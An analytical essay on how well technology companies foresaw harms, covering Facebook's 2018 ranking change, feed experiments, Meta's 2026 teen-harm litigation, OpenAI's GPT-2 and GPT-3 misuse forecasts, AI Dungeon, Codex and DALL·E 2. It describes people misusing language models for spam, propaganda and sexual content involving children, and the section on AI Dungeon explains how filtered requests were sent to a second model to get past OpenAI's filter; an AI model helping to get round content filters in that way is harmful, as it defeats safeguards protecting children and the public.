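Facebook announced a larger change in January 2018. Mosseri, the head of News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that Facebook would now predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show these higher up. His examples were a friend seeking advice, a friend asking for travel recommendations, and "a news article or video prompting lots of discussion". Posts from friends and family would also take priority over public content.

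Mosseri said that Pages, the public profiles of publishers and businesses, might see their reach, video viewing and referral traffic fall, and that the biggest losses would go to those whose posts people rarely reacted to or commented on. Facebook would also continue to demote "engagement-bait", posts that try to game the system by goading people into commenting. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, predicted that "the time people spend on Facebook and some measures of engagement will go down", but he expected that "the time you do spend on Facebook will be more valuable". He said that research had linked passive viewing, especially of video, with poorer well-being.

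Facebook had another reason, which it publicised much less. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and Hagey and Horwitz report that people inside the company feared users might eventually stop using Facebook. Metz, who covered the internal documents for CNN, writes that Facebook settled on the new measure quickly, in December 2017, and launched it early the next year. The company therefore wanted people to watch less and comment more, and Zuckerberg's forecast of lower engagement covered only part of that aim.

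Several of these predictions came true. Time spent on Facebook fell, while the decline in comments slowed and the number of people using the platform each day mostly improved in tests that August. Publishers lost traffic, as Facebook had warned. In the first half of 2018, traffic fell by 12% at ABC News, 13% at BuzzFeed, 46% at Breitbart and 53% at the local news site Topix, compared with the previous six months. Those figures cover traffic from all sources, so it is uncertain how much of the decline Facebook caused, though Topix's former chief executive said Facebook was its main source of traffic at the time.

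The claim about value proved less accurate. Facebook's researchers found that content shared by close connections was more trustworthy and that people considered it more meaningful. But in repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said the quality of their feeds had gone down.

### What publishers and parties did next

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best. He pointed to a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" were guilty of saying, which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals did poorly. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had lost traffic and had an interest in getting the ranking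 change reversed, but Facebook's data scientists took the complaint seriously and cited it in a memo about "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

Political parties told Facebook much the same. In an internal report from April 2019, two of the company's researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the algorithm. Spanish parties had learnt that "harsh attacks on their opponents net the highest engagement". The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India, and some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform.

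This is unusually direct evidence of adaptation, but it comes largely from the parties' own accounts, and a party that has become more hostile may prefer to blame an algorithm. Outside measurements are harder to interpret. Constella Intelligence, a digital risk firm, found that the share of insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics and society rose by 43% over 15 months. But that period began before the ranking change, during the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which could easily have made people angrier on their own.

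The company's data scientists traced part of the problem to reshares. The system scored a post higher if it predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. The company called this part of the score "downstream MSI", short for "meaningful social interactions". A post could therefore rise in someone's feed because it was likely to start arguments among strangers. Facebook reduced this part of the score for civic and health content in spring 2020, after early tests showed that doing so curbed false posts. It was also making the change in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar, the latter of which had been the subject of an earlier human rights assessment.

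Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed going further. According to her April 2020 memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if there was a "material tradeoff" with the engagement measure. In August 2021 Facebook announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political content.

When the documents became public that September, Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, rejected the larger accusation, writing, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No". He said that some partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before platforms such as Facebook existed. Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* also reported the company's statement that the change was meant to improve people's experience. Lars Backstrom,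 a vice president of engineering, told the *Journal* that people will exploit any optimisation in some way, so Facebook had a team to find and limit the damage.

Stone's answer is reasonable, but he was responding to a stronger claim than the one in the memos. Facebook's researchers had said that the change rewarded outrage and that publishers and political parties had noticed, not that it caused the world's divisions.

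### Adapting to a rule is different from misusing a tool

A party that posts more attacks on its opponents isn't misusing Facebook or breaking its rules. It has no access to the ranking system and probably doesn't know the exact weights, but it sees which of its posts do well and makes more of them. Similarly, a seller on a shopping site that ranks products by their reviews has good reason to ask only happy customers for reviews.

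This limits what a usage policy can do. Facebook could demote engagement bait because a request to "comment below" has a recognisable form. A harsh speech about taxes can attract as many comments without such a request, and Facebook could hardly forbid speeches like that without forbidding a large part of politics. Changing the ranking weights is more effective, but only the platform can do it, and publishers will still start learning the new rule, as video makers did on YouTube.

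Ordinary product tests are also less informative because publishers adapt to ranking changes. Platforms usually try a new ranking on a small random group of users and compare their behaviour with everyone else's. Such a test can measure how people respond to existing posts but not how publishers will respond, because a change affecting 1% of their readers gives them little reason to do anything differently. An accurate, favourable result can therefore be a poor forecast for the following year.

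James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, said that the platform had grown too complex for the company to understand how the change might backfire. That is plausible for details such as the 80% figure from Poland, which nobody could have been expected to predict. But Mosseri had told publishers in the announcement that discussion would bring them reach, and the comments under news articles already showed which subjects produce the most discussion. Facebook correctly named publishers among those who would respond, but its announcement did not mention political parties, and it predicted only the crudest version of the response. To do better, it would have had to ask how each group of posters could gain from the new weights. Very large platforms could address that question in the yearly risk reports that EU law now requires of them.

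By April 2019, Facebook's own researchers had described the adaptation in writing, so foresight was no longer the main issue. The company still had to decide how much engagement it would give up to reduce the adaptation.

### Experiments on what ranking does

Internal memos show what a company's staff believed. To find out what ranking does to a feed, researchers need to compare the ranked feed with another, usually a *reverse-chronological* feed, which shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first.

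When Twitter introduced a ranked home timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users on the chronological one as a control group. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared this group, which included nearly 2 million daily active accounts, with a sample of 4% of the other users. The study examined posts from 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries between 1 April and 15 August 2020. It measured *amplification*, the percentage by which the share of people who saw at least one post from a given set was higher in the ranked group than in the control group. An amplification of 0% means the two shares were equal, and 100% means the ranked group's share was twice as large.

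In six of the seven countries, ranking favoured the largest mainstream party of the right over that of the left. The gap was widest in Canada, where ranking amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%. In Britain it amplified the Conservatives by 176% and Labour by 112%, and in Germany the difference was not statistically significant. The far left and far right generally gained less than moderate parties in the same country, contrary to a common belief about such systems. Among news outlets, ranking favoured partisan ones over neutral ones, but the comparison between left and right depended on which of two media-bias ratings the team used.

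Ranking amplified parties on the right more than parties on the left, but it did not amplify individual politicians on the right more than those on the left. Huszár and colleagues explain this apparent contradiction by pointing out that politicians' audiences can overlap. When ranking shows posts by two politicians from the same party to 100 extra people each, the party gains 200 readers if the two groups are entirely different, but only 100 if they are the same people.

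The study shows that ranking changed who saw what, but not why. The gap could have arisen without anyone at Twitter intending to help the right, and the team suggests that parties' different strategies on the platform might explain it. People in the control group still saw posts that users with ranked feeds had chosen to share, which probably made the measured differences too small. Twitter had also used the experiment to improve its ranking, so the ranking being tested kept changing. Both groups saw posts by politicians who had already had four years to learn what did well on a ranked timeline, so the comparison misses most of any effect ranking had on how politicians write.

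Milli and colleagues asked whether people wanted to see the posts that Twitter's ranking selected for them. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten posts in each person's ranked feed before the person could see them, and the team also collected the ten newest posts from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated both sets, mixed together in random order. For each post, they said what emotions it expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

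The ranked posts expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much ratings normally vary). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Readers felt somewhat worse about their opponents afterwards (0.17) and slightly better about their own side (0.08). They did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm had selected, although earlier experiments at Twitter had shown that ranking increased the time people spent there. Together, these results count against YouTube's 2012 assumption that more time on a platform means people like what they see.

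The researchers had expected the ranked feed to leave people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because they thought a platform would want users to come back in a good mood. Participants did report feeling happier, but they also reported more anger, sadness and anxiety.

Milli and colleagues also built an alternative feed from the posts that each person said they valued most. It contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more posts that agreed with the person's existing views, which would be a drawback of ranking by stated preference. Publishers would presumably adapt to that rule too. The audit measured paid online participants' reactions to a handful of posts, and it can't show whether any change in their opinions outlasted the survey.

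Different measures can give different impressions of the same platform. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) describes an experiment that tracked people's Twitter feeds for three weeks and, in the second week, randomly restricted each person to either the ranked or the chronological feed. The ranked feed contained less news, but the news was less extreme, slightly more reliable and less closely matched to the reader's politics. This does not refute the audit by Milli and colleagues, because a feed can contain both better news articles and angrier posts.

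Experiments on Facebook and Instagram tested for longer-lasting effects on opinion. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to move randomly chosen volunteers in the United States to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. Those with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. But the team found no significant change in their polarisation, either on the issues or in their feelings about the other party. In a companion experiment, researchers removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. Participants saw less political news and knew less about current events, but the researchers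 again detected no effect on polarisation.

These results count against the idea that switching off ranking would quickly make an individual less partisan. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of Facebook's 2018 change. Everybody else stayed on the normal feed, politicians and publishers kept posting for it, and three months is a short time to undo years of political experience. Facebook was also running emergency measures against misinformation around the election, which may have made the normal feed milder than usual. The internal memos and the experiments can both be right, because the memos described what parties had started to post and the experiments measured what readers came to think.

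### What the companies knew about young users

The most expensive dispute over what platforms knew concerns children. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Facebook knew Instagram could harm the mental health and body image of teenagers, particularly girls. State attorneys general then investigated, and 29 states sued Meta in 2023. Their main allegation was that Meta deliberately designed features to addict children and hid this from the public (Associated Press, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial over teen*, 2026).

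Juries began to hear such cases in 2026. On 25 March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. She won $6 million in damages. In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Both companies appealed (NewsRadio WFLA, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026).

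The states' trial opened in Oakland, California, in August. Their lawyer told the jury that Meta had hidden what it knew about harm to children and put profits first, while Meta called its safety practices best in class, according to Law360's *'Profits Won'*. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company designed its products around how often and how long people used them, even at the expense of their mental well-being. If he is right, heavy use by teenagers was hardly unforeseen, because it was the use Meta intended, in larger amounts than was good for them.

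Mosseri, who by then ran Instagram, also testified. When the states revealed that Instagram's in-house lawyers had removed data from a presentation on teen safety to reduce "litigation exposure risk", he replied that "this is all news to me", according to Law360's *'News To Me'*. Internal documents are less candid, and so weaker evidence of what a company expected, once lawyers have edited them with a future trial in mind.

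On 26 August, Meta settled for $17 billion, about 8% of its 2025 revenue, before Zuckerberg could testify or the jury could decide whether the allegations were true. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved the deal the same day. Meta agreed to set a hard cap on children's daily time on Facebook and Instagram, stop push notifications during school hours and limit the display of "like" counts. Several of these terms restrict the behaviour that engagement ranking encourages. In a later version of the Associated Press story, Ortutay and Chan (2026) quote Meta as saying that it wanted "to get this right for parents and teens" and report that it urged its rivals to adopt similar measures.

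The evidence from these cases is mostly about what Meta learnt after its products were in use, and less about what anyone predicted beforehand. More of the planning documents might have become public at a second Los Angeles trial in the autumn, but Meta settled with a plaintiff during jury selection. Snap, the company behind Snapchat and the last defendant left, settled on 2 November, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*.

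## GPT-2 and GPT-3, 2019 to 2022: disinformation expected, spam and role-play found

OpenAI left a fuller record than Meta of what it expected from its language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. Before it released the full version of GPT-2, it published the misuses it feared, and in 2022 it described what it had caught people doing with GPT-3.

### The forecast of February 2019

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Anyone who typed an opening sentence could get a page or more of fairly coherent prose in return. OpenAI, in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), expected such systems to lead to writing assistants, more capable dialogue agents, and better translation and speech recognition. It also listed four malicious uses:

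- writing misleading news articles
- impersonating people online
- automating abusive or faked posts on social media
- automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money)

The company allowed for "other applications we can't yet anticipate". It gave no probabilities or dates and did not rank the four misuses, but it then discussed disinformation campaigns and political trolling and barely mentioned spam again.

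OpenAI reported that GPT-2 produced a reasonable sample about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit, and that it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. But the company had also trained a version on Amazon reviews that could write new reviews with a chosen star rating, so it had already demonstrated a tool that a dishonest seller might want.

Because of these concerns, OpenAI withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, and released a version with 124 million. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could build a copy, but hoped that withholding the model would reduce the number who did and allow more time for debate.

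### Four releases and the tests between them

OpenAI released a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in May 2019, a 774-million version in August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, it shared the larger versions with four research groups. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI and these groups found. Most of its writers worked at OpenAI, so it is largely the developer's own account.

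Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University tested how convincing GPT-2's news stories were by giving it the opening of a *New York Times* article and letting it write the rest. At first they picked the most readable results by hand, and survey participants rated the best stories from the two largest versions about as credible as the real article. Because hand-picking hides bad output, they used an automatic process in a second study that screened out only common glitches. Participants rated each story for clarity, accuracy and believability, which the researchers combined into a credibility score out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full model 6.91.

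OpenAI said that the small final increase of 0.19 points made it more inclined to release the full model. This was reasonable, but OpenAI was comparing the new model with one it had released less than three months earlier. If each release is judged against the previous one, small increases can add up to a large one without any single release looking risky. And because the survey measured how readers judged a single article, it could not show whether anyone would want to produce thousands.

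OpenAI also trained a detector that distinguished the full model's output from ordinary web text with about 95% accuracy. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a detector in real use would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. At 95%, a detector raises too many false alarms when few posts are machine-written. If 100 of 10,000 posts are machine-written and the detector is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds, it catches 95 of the 100 but also flags 495 of the 9,900 human posts, so about five in six flagged posts are human-written. People misusing the model could make detection harder by training it further. When OpenAI trained it further on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of an earlier, simpler detection method fell from about 84% to 76%.

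To test one of the misuses, researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism trained copies of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, then analysed the keywords and topics in the output. The model picked up each ideology fairly quickly and produced consistent propaganda. An existing detector recognised only a small share of these texts, but it almost never flagged human writing, so several flagged texts from one account could still justify suspicion. The experiment showed that an extremist group could use GPT-2 to produce propaganda, but it didn't indicate whether any group was likely to do so.

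To look for misuse, OpenAI monitored forums where people organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It divided potential misusers into people with few skills, programmers who could build something like a spam tool, and *advanced persistent threats*, well-funded groups such as those backed by states. People discussed misusing GPT-2 after the launch, but they showed little understanding of the technology, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI found nobody sharing malicious code. In November it announced that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and released the full model.

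### Why did so little happen?

GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing. Hugh Zhang, a language researcher, argued in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that none of the samples OpenAI had shown was good enough for direct misuse. Professional threat analysts whom OpenAI consulted took a similar view in 2020, because nobody had convincingly shown that language models beat existing ways of producing text. OpenAI's researchers added that a propaganda bot that writes sensibly 99% of the time still needs a person to catch the other 1%, which limits the savings. On this evidence, OpenAI overestimated GPT-2, but its forecast concerned "systems like GPT-2" and had no deadline, so one quiet year could not prove it wrong.

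Jack Clark, who worked on GPT-2 at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic, thinks the problem was timing. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes an essay in which Clark compares AI forecasting to financial trading, where people can be right about what will happen but have little chance of predicting when. Later events support him, although any forecast without a date can be defended as too early. OpenAI had found spammers using GPT-3 by 2022, and influence operations took up chat models from 2023. In a passage quoted in *gpt2 five years on*, Clark says that for policy he prefers a few ideas that would be good in any future to a confident bet on a particular risk.

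Misuse of GPT-2 may also have happened without being observed. OpenAI had no logs from people who downloaded the model, and spammers had no reason to disclose which tool they used. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out work by criminal groups or states, and they knew that several governments had experimented with the model. Detectors were too unreliable to use for searching the web for its output. A large campaign might have attracted attention through its network of accounts, even if nobody realised that a machine had written the posts, but small-scale spam could easily have passed unnoticed.

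The final possibility is that the delay worked. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes OpenAI's aim as gaining time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. The delay seems to have done little to keep the technology from misusers, because other people soon built their own versions. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. That month, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience in language modelling, released a copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which anyone could try through a web page. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided.

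A full-size model was public for about three months before OpenAI released its own, and OpenAI's monitoring still found no sign of misuse. If only the delay had been preventing misuse, some should have appeared that autumn. The delay may still have kept less skilled people from getting such a model between February and August, but its effect depended on whether other researchers published theirs. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also replicated GPT-2 and planned to publish his version, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. In *Addendum*, he explains that even an imperfect copy might give someone a shortcut to a more powerful model.

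The delay is easier to defend as a way of gaining time to prepare. The credibility surveys, the extremism experiment and much of the work on detection took place during those nine months. The developers of GROVER, a similar model for writing fake news, were similarly cautious about releasing it. But Gokaslan and colleagues argued that publishing large models helps defenders, because such models were then the best tools for detecting machine-written text.

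To train their copy of GPT-2, the Brown students had to rebuild OpenAI's unpublished collection of web pages. Nobody seems to have planned for the rebuilt collection to become popular, but four years later people were downloading it almost 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

### The argument over withholding the model

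Most academic language researchers criticized OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2, according to Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), written one day after the announcement. They said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was seeking publicity. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that opinion was still divided in August over whether the decision was a smart precaution or a stunt.

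Zhang made a more careful case against withholding models. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. He argued that governments have to restrict access to bombs because knowing about them does not protect anyone, but that a deceptive technology loses much of its power once people know what it can do. Stalin's officials could fool the public by erasing his enemies from photographs because few people knew this was possible, while Photoshop has done relatively little damage because everyone knows about it. Zhang thought that withholding models would slow research and leave fewer people aware of what the models could do, although he accepted that a short delay with a fixed end date could sometimes make sense.

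*OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, The Gradient, defended the company and questioned the widespread belief that access to AI is good in itself. The Cornell results also give some reason to doubt Zhang's optimism. Many participants who noticed mistakes in GPT-2's stories explained them away because the story as a whole seemed plausible. Knowing that machines can write fake news does not necessarily make a reader suspicious of a particular article. On the other hand, OpenAI's announcement probably drew far more public attention to machine-written text than an ordinary release would have, so withholding the model may have spread some of the awareness that Zhang wanted.

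### GPT-3 and what the logs revealed

From June 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API instead of posting the weights as it had for GPT-2. A month earlier, its paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) had given a longer list of potential misuses: misinformation, spam, phishing, abuse of legal and governmental processes, fraudulent student essays, and invented stories told to win a victim's trust. The paper warned that malicious uses are hard to anticipate because people often apply a model in a setting its makers never intended. It also reported that OpenAI's researchers had found no successful misuse of language models on the forums they monitored since the first months of GPT-2.

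The API gave OpenAI much better evidence. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022) reports that the company had stopped "hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3 for purposes well beyond disinformation. OpenAI had not foreseen some of these uses, and others it had foreseen were more common than it expected. Its examples were spam for dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies. OpenAI had first designed its rules and detection systems around the risks it expected, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from its coding model.

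OpenAI predicted spam in both 2019 and 2020 but misjudged how common it would be. Racist role-play is harder to match with anything on its lists. In 2019 it warned about automated abuse on social media, where a person uses the model to attack someone else. Someone who acts out a racist fantasy with the model may be the only person who ever reads the result, so the motive, the audience and the safeguards that might help are all different.

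*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), which appeared a year and a half after the API opened, shares OpenAI's focus on deception and attack. It groups malicious uses under disinformation, fraud and manipulation, harmful code, and surveillance and censorship. Medical spam fits under fraud, but racist role-play doesn't fit well under any of the four groups.

The 2022 review is valuable but too vague to show how common each kind of misuse was. OpenAI did not say how many of the hundreds were spammers, how many were propagandists or how much text each produced, only that it was looking for ways to share statistics. Its count presumably under-represents state-backed groups, which are harder to catch. OpenAI also reviewed customers' plans, which may have discouraged propagandists from applying. OpenAI admitted that it had also been wrong about how frequent different misuses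 would be. Influence operations, though rarer, may still have deserved more attention, because a single successful one could do more damage than a great deal of spam.

### A limit on the length of answers

One of OpenAI's early safeguards was a poor rule based on a mistaken prediction of misuse. Past influence operations had employed people to write long, misleading articles. OpenAI assumed that such operations would use GPT-3 to write them instead, so it capped how much text the model could produce at once.

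OpenAI then let a small number of customers generate longer texts in a pilot study, and found that the length limits had little effect on how often people broke its rules. It came to believe that short posts that amplify misleading content, or make it look popular, could be the greater danger. Length limits don't prevent these posts, and they do little to stop a determined propagandist, who can ask for an article one paragraph at a time. They probably do most to hinder ordinary customers who want a long report or story.

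A language model can write a thousand different comments about an existing article, which used to require a large staff. OpenAI had understandably focused on whole news stories, because long articles take human writers the most time. The Cornell surveys shared that focus, so they could not have revealed the mistake. OpenAI discovered it by relaxing the rule for a few customers and watching the results.

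### AI Dungeon

The best-documented surprise was AI Dungeon, a game launched in December 2019 by Latitude, a start-up in Utah. Players type what their character does, and a language model writes what happens next. The game ran on GPT-2 and attracted 100,000 players in its first month, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). Latitude switched to GPT-3 in July 2020. OpenAI promoted the game as an example of what its technology could do, and exempted Latitude from the filters for sexual content and hate speech that most customers had to use.

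OpenAI said a new monitoring system had revealed in April 2021 that some players were prompting AI Dungeon to write sexual scenes involving children. It demanded immediate action from Latitude, the game's developer. Latitude hurriedly introduced a filter, which flagged phrases such as "8-year-old laptop", and planned to have staff read flagged stories. Many players were furious that anyone would read their private fiction.

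Sexual content was a large part of how people used the game. One player used a security flaw to download several hundred thousand adventures from four days in April, analysed 188,000 of them, and found that 31% contained words suggesting they were sexually explicit. Searching for words is a crude way to identify explicit stories, and most of these stories may have involved only adults, which Latitude allowed. But the analysis covered private stories that players had not chosen to share, so its sample represents ordinary use unusually well.

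In May 2020, OpenAI's researchers listed "game narrative generation" among the benefits of language models, but they did not foresee what many players would want from such games. Evidence of this was already public. Nick Walton, co-founder of Latitude, had acknowledged on Reddit that sexual content was a problem in AI Dungeon within days of the game's 2019 launch, and in its early months players had pointed out that the model sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. OpenAI could have spent a few hours on the game's forums and learned much of what its monitoring found 16 months after the launch.

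Latitude's account differs from OpenAI's. In AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, the company says it noticed players publishing such stories in early 2021 and itself began the discussions with OpenAI, which then changed its content policy to forbid the stories. It also says many players were not to blame, because both the data Latitude had used to adapt the model and OpenAI's underlying model contained unsafe material, so the game could introduce forbidden content unprompted. Latitude's automatic system then banned some players for text they hadn't written. Misuse usually implies a deliberate choice, which some of these players had not made.

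OpenAI and Latitude reached a compromise in August 2021. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* explains that when a player's request triggered OpenAI's filter, Latitude would send it to one of its own models, which applied only Latitude's rules. Players could continue, but more slowly. OpenAI's records would therefore show less forbidden content even if players' behaviour had not changed.

Steven Adler, who led product safety at OpenAI in 2021, described the episode in a 2025 *New York Times* opinion piece, which DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*. He writes that after months of debate OpenAI banned all erotic uses of its models. The main worry was some users' intense attachment to chatbots, particularly among people with poor mental health. Neither OpenAI's 2019 list nor its 2020 discussion of misuse mentions emotional attachment, so the company learnt about this risk while dealing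 with a different one. In October 2025 Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced that OpenAI would allow erotic content for verified adults, but Adler doubted that the risk had gone away.

### The models customers preferred

OpenAI also failed to predict the commercial success of InstructGPT, a family of models it trained to do what the user asked. The original GPT-3 instead continues whatever text it receives. If someone types "Write a thank-you note to my aunt", it may add several more requests of the same kind, because such lists appear on the web. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to make progress on *alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, and originally had no commercial reason for doing so.

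By 2022, customers overwhelmingly preferred InstructGPT to the original models. It stuck to the task more often, produced false or harmful text less often, and needed fewer examples of what the user wanted. OpenAI had predicted more capable dialogue agents in 2019, but it had not expected research into long-term safety to produce the most popular version of its product, or the same approach to lead to ChatGPT at the end of 2022.

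### Codex and the growth of coding

OpenAI did not include programming in its list of expected uses for GPT-2, but by July 2019 a former intern had used the model to build Deep TabNine, a tool that completes lines of code. OpenAI listed code completion among the benefits of language models in the GPT-3 paper, and in July 2021 it introduced Codex, a GPT model trained further on public code. The Codex paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), contains a much more detailed forecast than those for GPT-2 and GPT-3.

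The researchers expected Codex to help programmers navigate unfamiliar projects, help students learn, and let people who can't program describe what they want and get a draft of the code. In ordinary use, they worried most that people would rely on Codex too much, because it could suggest code that looked right but was not. They also thought users would find it harder to stay vigilant as the models improved.

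The researchers tested several of the risks they named. When they asked Codex to create encryption keys, a significant fraction of the keys were clearly insecure, and larger versions of the model were not reliably better. Codex was poor at writing some common kinds of attack code, but it easily wrote a program that encrypts every file in a folder, which could form part of ransomware. It was worse at finding security flaws than even simple existing tools. The researchers concluded that Codex did not materially lower the barrier to making malware. They also predicted that sufficiently capable models would excel at finding subtle flaws, which had proved correct by 2026.

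OpenAI's economic forecast for Codex was more cautious. OpenAI thought the model might "somewhat reduce" the cost of producing software, but that the effect would be limited because engineers also spend time on meetings, design and maintenance. If writing code takes up 30% of an engineer's week, a tool that doubles the speed of writing it saves 15% of the week, and even a tool that writes code instantly would save only 30%.

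This reasoning was sound for Codex, which mostly completed short pieces of code from a description. By 2026 the limit was much looser because the tools had spread to the rest of the job. A programmer could give a coding agent an entire task, and the agent would read the existing project, edit many files, run the tests and correct its mistakes. Programming had also become one of the main uses of general-purpose assistants, according to Anthropic's usage figures. OpenAI's researchers had mentioned that such tools might help with tests, documentation and code review, but they did not predict that people would hand over so much of the work at once, or that coding would become such a large share of all use.

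The Codex paper said its analysis was based on the models of 2021 unless stated otherwise. For the longer term, it said that effects on jobs "could be more substantial", that some programmers might lose their roles, and that poor generated code might shift work from writing to reviewing. It gave no dates or amounts, explaining that precise prediction is difficult before there are users or a market to observe. An employer deciding in 2021 how many junior programmers to train could have learnt from it the possible direction of the effects, but not their size or timing. A follow-up paper, *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022), recommended developing tools to forecast the economic effects of future models.

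## Image generators, 2022 to 2026: harms that were foreseen and happened anyway

In April 2022, nine months after the Codex paper, OpenAI published a set of warnings about DALL·E 2, which turns a written description into an image and can alter part of an existing one. Other companies soon released similar systems, and some of their users made sexual images of real women and children. OpenAI had misjudged which misuses of GPT-3 would be common, but developers of image generators had warned of this abuse in at least general terms. The harder question is why their warnings did so little to prevent it.

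### How an image generator alters a photograph

DALL·E 2 and many later systems are *diffusion models*. The developer adds random noise to a very large number of captioned images and trains a neural network to estimate the noise. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, using the user's words to guide each step towards a matching image. To edit a photograph, it keeps some parts and generates the rest in the same way, so it can change a person's clothes or background while leaving the face as it was. Skilled photo editors could already do this by hand, but it took time.

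### The warnings of April 2022

Fawzi's *DALL·E 2* lists six headings from OpenAI's risk document for the model: explicit content, bias, harassment, disinformation, economic effects and copyright. According to a passage in the AI Incident Database, such models could also affect "how people perceive the authenticity of content more generally". Almost any harmful picture fits under at least one of the six headings, so the list was bound to cover most of the harms that followed. But a reader in 2022 could not tell from the headings alone which harm would be the most common.

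OpenAI took more precautions with DALL·E 2 than it had with GPT-3. In February 2022 it asked 23 outside researchers to look for flaws, and one of their main suggestions was to start with trusted users only. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) reports that OpenAI agreed and admitted about 400 staff, board members and hand-picked academics and artists, for non-commercial use. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that the company had also removed violent and sexual images from the training data, and that this filtering led the model to draw fewer women in general.

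One of OpenAI's warnings was that the DALL·E 2 preview, even if it did no direct harm, "could motivate various actors to increase their investment in related technologies and tactics". Casper, Christoffersen and Yew complain in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat* that OpenAI mentioned the problem of copycats only in passing. This is a little unfair, because Vox quotes a more direct sentence than the one they cite. They still have a point about emphasis, since other groups had already copied GPT-2 and GPT-3, and a rival to DALL·E 2 appeared within months.

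### What the figure of 0.05% measured

*DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) gave OpenAI's first figures in May 2022, about a month into the preview. Users had made more than 3 million images. OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that people downloaded or shared publicly as possible violations of its content policy, and human reviewers had confirmed about 30% of those, or fewer than 15 per 100,000 downloaded or shared images.

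The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 is pretty compliant but who is responsible anyway* reported the percentage as a share of all generated images, which OpenAI had not said. OpenAI also didn't say how many images people downloaded or shared, so outsiders could not turn the percentage into a count.

The low rate shows that OpenAI caught few violations among the images that left its system. It is much weaker evidence of how the public would behave, because OpenAI had chosen the early users and closed their accounts if reviewers confirmed a violation. It had also asked them not to share realistic images that included faces, which are the pictures most likely to humiliate a real person. The rate also leaves out requests that the text filter refused, so twenty refused attempts to make pornography would not have affected it.

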